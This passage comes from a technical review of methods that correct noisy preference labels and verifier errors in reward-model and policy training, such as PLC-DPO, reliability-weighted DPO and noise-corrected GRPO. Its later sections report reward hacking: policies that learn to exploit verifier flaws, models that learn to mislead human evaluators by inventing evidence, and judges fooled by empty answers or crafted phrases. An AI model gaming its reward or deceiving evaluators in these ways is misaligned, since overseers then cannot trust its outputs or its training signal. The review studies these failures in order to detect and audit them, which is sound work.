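This may explain some of the method's poor results at finding errors. When the researchers flipped 5% of labels, choosing hard pairs, the flipped pairs had an average "reversed" weight of 0.07, lower than the 0.28 for untouched pairs. The flipped pairs had the higher average only in the test with 30% flips (0.55 against 0.43). The method did better in a separate test with 20% of labels flipped (0.47 against 0.20). On the MultiPref dataset, the "tie" weight was higher for pairs that most raters had called a tie than for unanimous pairs, as it should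 be, but only slightly (0.100 against 0.081).

PLC-DPO nevertheless beat ordinary DPO in 60.5% of comparisons across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, while robust DPO did so in 55.5%. On two fairly clean datasets, however, PLC-DPO only matched DPO, and on a third, robust DPO did better than PLC-DPO (78.9% against 74.3%). Removing the option to reverse labels lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate in one set of tests from 59.0% to 51.6%.

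### Leaving out inconsistent answers

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, uses similar answers as well as the answer itself to assess a label. It works with labels on single answers. Like CleanRM, it uses optimal transport, but to match labelled answers to the model's predictions. The matching minimises the distance between the paired texts plus the loss of the predictions against the labels.

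Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the data and ignores the rest during training. Suppose a rater labels an answer "bad", but the model gives it and all similar answers a 95% chance of being good. Matching the label to any of these predictions carries a penalty of at least −log 0.05, or 3.0, compared with 0.05 for a "good" label on the same answer. The "bad" label is therefore among the first that SelectiveRM drops. This protection fails if the model has already memorised the "bad" label, because the label then matches the model's prediction for that answer with almost no penalty.

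The method still depends partly on the error rate, because κ should be close to the share of correct labels. In an example with artificial data, the matching excluded all the wrong labels once κ had fallen to 0.6. To show how common errors are, the paper uses Cleanlab, which flags labels that disagree with a model's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, another set of human preferences.

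The two high figures are doubtful as error rates. Both datasets consist of comparisons, and an answer that lost a comparison may still be good. Comparisons between similarly good answers also inflate the figures, as they inflate flip rates inferred from agreement. Setting κ to 0.61 for HH-RLHF could therefore discard many correct labels.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback* (ICML 2026) presents SelectiveRM, which outperformed existing methods on several benchmarks. SelectiveRM leaves out some answers, and its theoretical guarantee limits the true loss only on the answers it keeps.

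### One reliability weight per comparison

Luo and colleagues developed reliability-weighted DPO, published in October 2026, which is closest to forward correction. It replaces the single flip rate with a weight w for every comparison, between 0 and 1. If Δ is the reward gap in the recorded direction, the chance of the recorded label is

**wσ(Δ) + (1 − w)σ(−Δ).**

This is forward correction with ε = 1 − w. As in Crowd-BT, a label with weight ½ therefore has no effect, and a label with weight 0 is treated as the opposite label.

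Without a further constraint, the weights would make the labels meaningless. Reversing a label that the scores contradict by g points lowers its loss by exactly g, so the model would reverse every label it disagreed with. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty for distrust. With u = −log w, the penalty is

λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that.

The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises steeply at first, so most labels keep their full weight. It then levels off, so a complete reversal incurs only a finite penalty. The constants λ and a determine how strong a contradiction must be before the weight falls, and whether the weight can reach zero.

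Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the language model. To compute the weights, the method divides each gap by a robust estimate of the gaps' standard deviation. Unlike PLC-DPO, it doesn't subtract the average, so it never lowers the weight of a label that the model's scores support. In the language-model experiments, a label kept its full weight unless the scores contradicted it by more than 0.85 standard deviations. The weight is about 0.64 at 2 standard deviations and never falls below 0.54, so those runs reduced the influence of suspect labels without reversing any. Luo and colleagues recommend other constants for obvious errors, and with those the method reverses labels that the scores contradict by more than 1.87 standard deviations.

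### What one label can reveal

No method can identify all the flipped labels, even if it knows the true rewards. When a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped, the best rule is to call it flipped if it favours the worse answer. This rule is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), as given earlier. If only 20% of labels are flipped, the best rule for reward gaps |Δ| below 1.39 is never to call a label flipped, because even a label that favours the worse answer is more likely to be intact.

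For large gaps the error is about e^(−|Δ|), so finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps somewhat larger than log n. For the 19,852 comparisons in the language-model experiments, log n is 9.9. A gap of that size corresponds to a preference of 99.995%, and few real pairs are that clear.

Luo and colleagues also prove that their method can recover the direction of the reward weights (their relative sizes) when a fixed share of labels is flipped. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that the first DPO fit points in roughly the right direction, and that the true gaps grow faster than log n as the dataset size n grows. The last assumption is idealised, because real raters don't become more decisive when a developer collects more data. The theory doesn't cover the settings used in the language-model runs. It also doesn't guarantee the right scale for the rewards,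 because the scale can be estimated only from close calls, where flipped labels look like ordinary disagreement.

The table shows the distance between the fitted and true weights, divided by the size of the true weights, at each flip rate in the earlier simulations with random flips.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 |
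| Robust DPO | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 | 0.667 |
| Forward correction (Copas) | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.300 | 0.424 | 0.630 |
| Reliability weights | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.612 |

Reliability weights did much better than the corrections when no labels were flipped, but the corrections still assumed a positive flip rate in that test. A developer whose audit found no errors would set ε = 0, which reduces both corrections to the ordinary loss and avoids the problem. When labels were flipped, forward correction did slightly better than reliability weights at a 10% flip rate and slightly worse at higher rates. For random errors, then, a developer who already has a good estimate of ε gains little from reliability weights.

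The weights are more useful for finding errors. When labels were flipped only on pairs with true gaps of at least 3.5, the method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 15% of the correct ones, so only about a third of its flags were right.

### How a method can beat clean labels

For the language-model test, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for two passes over UltraFeedback. The win rates below are against a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so 50 means the two models did equally well. The last column shows how often the trained model agreed with the original labels on held-out pairs.

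| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean, 10–30% | Label accuracy at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, true rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 66.9 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 | 65.3 |
| Robust DPO, true rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 61.2 |

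Both reweighting methods beat clean-label DPO at every flip rate. Correcting the added flips could at best make a method as good as clean-label DPO, so some of the gain must come from something else. The methods with the highest win rates at 30% flips also had the lowest label accuracy.

The likely reason is that models score higher on the benchmark when they move further from their starting point. On clean labels, DPO with one pass won only 37.8% of comparisons against DPO with two passes, so the baseline may still have been undertrained. Label smoothing, which limits reward gaps, came last, while robust DPO, which widens them, scored higher than DPO. The reweighting methods also let the gaps grow, because they give less weight to labels that conflict with what the model has learned so far. A fairer test would compare the reweighting methods with DPO at its best learning rate and number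 of passes.

The original labels may also contain errors that the reweighting methods override. The judge was Skywork, a reward model that disagreed with 22.9% of UltraFeedback labels in the PLC-DPO study, so a method could win by moving away from the labels and towards Skywork's preferences. In that study, PLC-DPO's win rate on 80 prompts with a larger Qwen model was 76.9% when judged by Skywork and 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers.

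Finding the flipped labels contributed little to the win rates. Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's weights from the final model at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The share of its correction that fell on flipped pairs equaled the flip rate each time, as it would with random guessing. Reliability weights put 26%, 43% and 51% of their correction on flipped pairs, but the two methods' win rates were almost the same.

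The experiment therefore doesn't show that reweighting makes an audit unnecessary. It also left out forward correction, although that method was only about a point better than robust DPO in the earlier DPO experiments by Wang and colleagues.

### When a model confirms its own mistakes

A method that uses the reward model's own scores to identify bad labels can reject the labels that would have corrected the model. Suppose most prompts in a dataset call for thorough answers, but a few ask for a quick fact and call for a short reply. The model has learned to score longer replies higher, and it scores the long reply 3 points above the short one on these prompts too. Of 1,000 labels on these prompts, 700 favour the short reply. The table shows the total pull of each group of labels on the score gap, taking 3 points as three standard deviations for the reliability weights.

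| Method | Pull towards the short reply | Pull towards the long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 667 | 14 |
| Forward correction, ε = 0.2 | 83 | 11 |
| Sigmoid loss | 32 | 14 |
| Reliability weights | 11 | 14 |
| Dropping contradicted labels | 0 | 14 |
| Reversing contradicted labels | 0 | 47 |

Forward correction slows the learning, as in the earlier padded-answer example, and so does the sigmoid loss. The majority still wins, though, because the same formula applies to votes for either reply. Reliability weights leave votes for the long reply at full strength and reduce the others to a weight of 0.57, so at this gap any majority below about 75% loses. If the contradicted labels are dropped or reversed, every remaining label supports the mistake. Other pairs with similar features might still correct the model, but a rare type of prompt has few of them.

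Luo and colleagues found a related problem in simulations where label flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality. When the features had a skewed distribution, the angle between the fitted and true weights averaged 34 degrees for the ordinary loss, 32 for reliability weights and 9 for training on correct labels. They explain that such flips can pull the first DPO fit in the wrong direction, and that their method then stays near that fit.

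Most of these methods wait to correct labels until the model has had some training. RIME first trains its reward model to predict how novel each situation is, and PLC-DPO starts with ordinary DPO. When 20% of labels were flipped, extending the ordinary DPO stage from 7% to 30% of training raised PLC-DPO's average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%, but hardly changed how well it identified the flipped labels. Neither result is much evidence about shared biases, because random flips don't all favor the same kind of response.

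In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues train two reward models that select each other's training data. Each model passes on the pairs whose labels best match its own predictions. By default, the share it passes on is 1 minus an estimated noise rate. With 40% of labels flipped, average accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 63.4% for ordinary training and 62.3% for the robust DPO loss. Models that selected their own data did worse, which suggests that they reinforced their own mistakes. A second model helps when the two make different mistakes, but both learn from the same raters and can learn the same bias.

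Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that the right weights can exactly cancel the shrinkage from rater errors. For a true gap of 2 and ε = 0.2, votes for the better answer need 2.75 times the weight of votes for the worse one. Since the true gap is unknown, a small network sets the weights from the model's own rewards. As an outside check, they train this network to keep the model's preferences stable when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. This can expose erratic judgements, but a model that always prefers the longer answer would also pass.

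A reviewer can check the method more directly by relabelling a random sample of the labels it dropped, reversed or weakened. In Luo and colleagues' language-model runs, only 24% to 50% of the flagged labels were ones they had flipped themselves. Relabelling 100 flagged pairs would estimate the share that the reviewer considers wrong to within about 10 percentage points, and sorting the pairs by length or topic could show whether the method was suppressing a particular view. The developer would have to pay for trusted labels, but for fewer than the 400 in the earlier audit.

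## From the reward model to the trained policy

A correction to the reward model changes the final language model only if the training method uses the property of the scores that the correction fixed. Choosing the best of n drafts uses only the order of the scores. With a constant flip rate, a correction changes that order when it changes how gaps of different sizes add up, as with answers A and D earlier, or when it stops the network from memorising wrong labels. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, but less than one might expect.

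### Which methods use the size of the rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy (the language model in training) has drifted from its starting point. The best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is their reward gap, so only the ratio Δ/β matters. If rater errors shrank every gap to 0.6 of its size, lowering β from 1 to 0.6 would produce the same policy as the original gaps did. A developer who tunes β would therefore correct for the shrinkage even without knowing about it.

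The actual shrinkage is uneven, but the same β applies to every prompt. Suppose that on one prompt the starting model writes two answers equally often, and the better one's reward is higher by 0.5. On another prompt, it writes an excellent answer 2% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise, with a reward gap of 4. With ε = 0.2, training the reward model without correction shrinks these gaps to 0.30 and 1.32.

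| Rewards and penalty | Better answer, close prompt | Excellent answer, other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 2% |
| True rewards, β = 1 | 62% | 53% |
| Uncorrected rewards, β = 1 | 57% | 7% |
| Uncorrected rewards, β = 0.33 | 71% | 53% |

Lowering β to 0.33 restores the excellent answer but pushes the policy too hard on the close prompt. If the developer instead picks the β that gives the same total drift as the true rewards did, the average true reward falls by less than 1% in this example.

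Uneven shrinkage does more harm when a developer adds a second reward, for example from an accurate safety checker. Suppose one answer is 4 points more helpful than its rival but 3.5 points less safe, and an answer to another prompt is 0.5 points more helpful than its rival but 0.7 points less safe. The first answer has a higher true total than its rival, and the second has a lower one. With uncorrected helpfulness scores, ranking the first pair correctly requires a weight on helpfulness above 2.65, while the second pair requires a weight below 2.36, so no single weight works for both. Forward correction would rank both pairs correctly, but if the assumed flip rate is too high, some gaps grow without limit and the penalty no longer restrains the policy on those prompts.

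Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training promotes or suppresses each answer. Multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the advantages, even if the constant differs between prompts. Uneven compression within a prompt does change them. Three answers with true rewards of 0, 2 and 4 have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If raters compared the better two only with the worst, the uncorrected rewards are 0, 0.99 and 1.32, and the advantages become −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98. Training then promotes the middle answer, even though its true advantage is 0.

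In all these cases, a correction that changes the order of the answers can matter much more than one that restores the scale of their rewards. That would fit the large downstream gains of CleanRM, which uses item-specific error rates.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

Many developers now train on binary rewards from a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects each answer. Verifiers make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. It also reports that a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

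El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the backward correction to such rewards during policy training. Their error model is the central equation: the verifier rejects a correct answer with probability μ and accepts a wrong one with probability ν. They replace each reward of 1 or 0 by

(reward − ν) / (1 − μ − ν),

which is CleanRM's recovered label with constant rates.

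To estimate the rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems, corrupted half of the correct solutions by changing numbers or inserting bugs, and counted how often a reward model misjudged the solutions. A positive score counted as acceptance. They then trained with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and APPS (programming problems).

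| Policy and task | Reward model | ν | μ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| | AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| | AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

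The gains reach 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. With one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, ν cancels when Dr.GRPO subtracts the group's mean, and the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant. It therefore can't have produced the gains by distinguishing false rewards from true ones. If the verifier accepts three of five answers, for example, the uncorrected advantages are 0.4 for the accepted answers and −0.6 for the rejected ones. With μ = 0.10 and ν = 0.20, the constant is 1/0.7, and the corrected advantages are 0.57 and −0.86. For AceMath the constant is 1.70. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser whose step size hardly depends on the overall scale of the gradient, so the constant mainly weakens the drift penalty relative to the reward. A developer could get nearly the same update by lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0059, but El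 Mansouri and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Chance may explain part of the gains, since Gupta and Joshi list this study among those that used a single random seed. In one test with artificial errors, the Llama model reached 71.0% with the correction and 65.7% when trained on error-free rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation.

Ordinary GRPO also cancels the constant, so the method changes the divisor too. The variance of the corrected rewards includes variance from the verifier's errors, which the method estimates and subtracts. With μ = 0.10, ν = 0.20 and half of the answers correct, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505, of which 0.255 comes from errors and 0.25 is the true variance. With only five answers per prompt, this estimate is rough. At the Llama reward model's error rates, a group with four accepted answers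 has an estimated true variance of −0.15. A small positive floor replaces this negative value, and the size of the update then depends on that floor.

With the new divisor, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with the Llama reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the corrected rewards without the new divisor, which by their algebra should give the same result as no correction. With the Llama reward model, accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% without correction. This 3.7-point drop is larger than either gain and probably shows how much two equivalent runs can differ, though they take it as evidence that the new divisor is necessary.

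### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

If constant error rates only weaken the training signal, longer training might make up for them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO without a drift penalty and find that the share b of bad answers to a prompt falls at a speed proportional to

(1 − μ − ν) × b²(1 − b)² / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. The policy improves as long as μ + ν is below 1 and gets worse above it. In their model, errors change how fast accuracy approaches 100% but not whether it gets there.

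The same formula explains why false positives slow learning more than false negatives do early in training. If 80% of answers are bad, a false negative rate of μ = 0.6 and a false positive rate of ν = 0.1 give s = 0.37. Swapping the two rates raises s to 0.47 and makes learning 23% slower, although μ + ν is unchanged. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With μ + ν = 0.7, it was 16.0 when false negatives were more common and 14.6 when false positives were.

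El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors lower the final accuracy when training includes a drift penalty, but the effect should be tiny at their settings. The expected reward gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 1 − μ − ν, so the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^((1 − μ − ν)/β). With β = 0.01, this factor is e^100 without errors and e^70 with μ = 0.20 and ν = 0.10. Either factor makes a correct answer practically certain. Limited training is a more likely reason for the losses they measured.

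*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing power closes the accuracy gap. It trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with artificial errors and varied the number of answers sampled per prompt. The gap persisted. Because sampling more answers per prompt is different from training for more steps, the result is stronger evidence against extra sampling as a practical remedy than against Rad and colleagues' theory.

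Cai, Wang and colleagues derive a backward and a forward correction for policy training in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate μ. One such weighting gives accepted answers μ and rejected answers μ − 1. Averaged over the verifier's errors, the weight is (1 − μ)μ + μ(μ − 1) = 0 for a correct answer and −(1 − μ − ν) for a wrong one, so training pushes down wrong answers for any false-positive rate ν below 1 − μ. Gupta and Joshi report that passing about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small second verifier is enough to estimate μ during training. When the false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

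Neither correction has been shown to work against errors that match the policy's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang in which the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

A policy can learn to trigger errors that depend on the answer, but not random ones. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. As *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the same finding, the damage depends on the pattern of the errors and not their overall rate.

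Such errors also make an earlier audit outdated. The flip rate it measured on old answers is still valid for the old labels, but not for correcting labels or a verifier's verdicts on the new policy's answers.

In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, with μ = 0.10 and ν = 0.20, the 400 bad answers could be 300 obvious failures, of which raters approve 5%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they approve 65%. These rates give the 80 false positives in the table. Training a policy with each answer's chance of approval as its reward and β = 0.25 then raises the share of good answers from 60% to 93%. But most of the remaining bad answers are subtle, so ν rises from 0.20 to 0.52 even though the raters haven't changed. A developer who kept the old rates would estimate that 4% of answers are bad, when the true figure is 7%.

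Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* how this growth can reinforce itself. Accepted errors contribute to the training gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so as that share grows, training pushes the policy harder towards further errors. A second effect depends on the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones. If these features are even stronger in accepted errors, learning to answer correctly also teaches the policy to produce those errors, but if they are weaker there, correct answers can prevail.

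Moya and colleagues also prove that even a complete training record can't reveal the problem. The prompts, answers and rewards can be identical whether the verifier accepts only correct answers or also accepts some wrong ones. Detecting the difference requires outside labels on accepted answers. Their method uses these labels to add a correction to each update, which makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely, provided that the correction outweighs the verifier's effect in the other direction. In a language-model experiment, the method reversed a decline in correctness.

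### How far evaluators' errors have risen

The best-known measurement using human evaluators is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages within three minutes, and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes. The evaluators saw outputs that 7-billion-parameter models produced before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

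| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preference model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. The false-positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain why those rates rose. The trained models learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests. If evaluators had rejected 20% of correct answers both before and after training with the general preference model, 1 − μ − ν would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.10, and a correction based on the first audit would have been far too weak.

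These figures come from small, old models. The evaluators had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, and the programming reward was weak by design. The figures show that the error rate can change a lot during one training run, but they are not a reliable estimate of how much it changes today.

Newer measurements mostly concern AI judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key whose false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models it judged grew stronger, although that comparison was across models, not within one training run. In a training run with a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. The fixed programming tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* accepted some wrong programs, but Gupta and Joshi report that this share did not grow over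 800 training steps.

### Auditing the current policy

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For human labels, each audit would need a fresh random sample of the current policy's answers, labeled by the usual raters and a trusted reviewer. An audit of a reward model or verifier needs labels only from the reviewer.

Audits require labelling more answers as the policy improves, because ν can be estimated only from bad answers. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in ν from 0.20 to 0.30 takes about 290 bad answers per audit. That means labelling 725 answers when 40% are bad and about 4,000 when 7% are. Detecting the rise to 0.52 in the example takes only about 30 bad answers per audit, but finding them at the 7% rate would still mean labelling more than 400 random answers.

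El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for how many good and bad answers guarantee an accurate estimate of 1 − μ − ν. For μ = 0.10 and ν = 0.20, the formula requires about 1,800 of each to come within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence. This covers the worst case, and ordinary standard errors suggest that about 200 of each would be enough. A more serious problem is that they estimated their rates on solutions they had corrupted themselves. A changed number in a correct solution may be much easier or harder to notice than the policy's own mistakes.

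Audits at the start and end can also miss a fast collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against an AI judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Catching this in time would require an audit every few dozen steps, though a reviewer could recognise such a crude failure from only a handful of accepted answers.

Stopping such a collapse requires removing the reward for the accepted error. Updating a single pair of rates after each audit would not do this, since in Dr.GRPO it only changes the constant that multiplies every advantage. When Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed verifier with a perfect one, they had to use the perfect one on every second step to prevent collapse. Retraining the judge on the errors the policy has found takes fewer resources. In the experiment with empty answers, retraining cut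 the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42, but a new search still found phrases that made the retrained judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.
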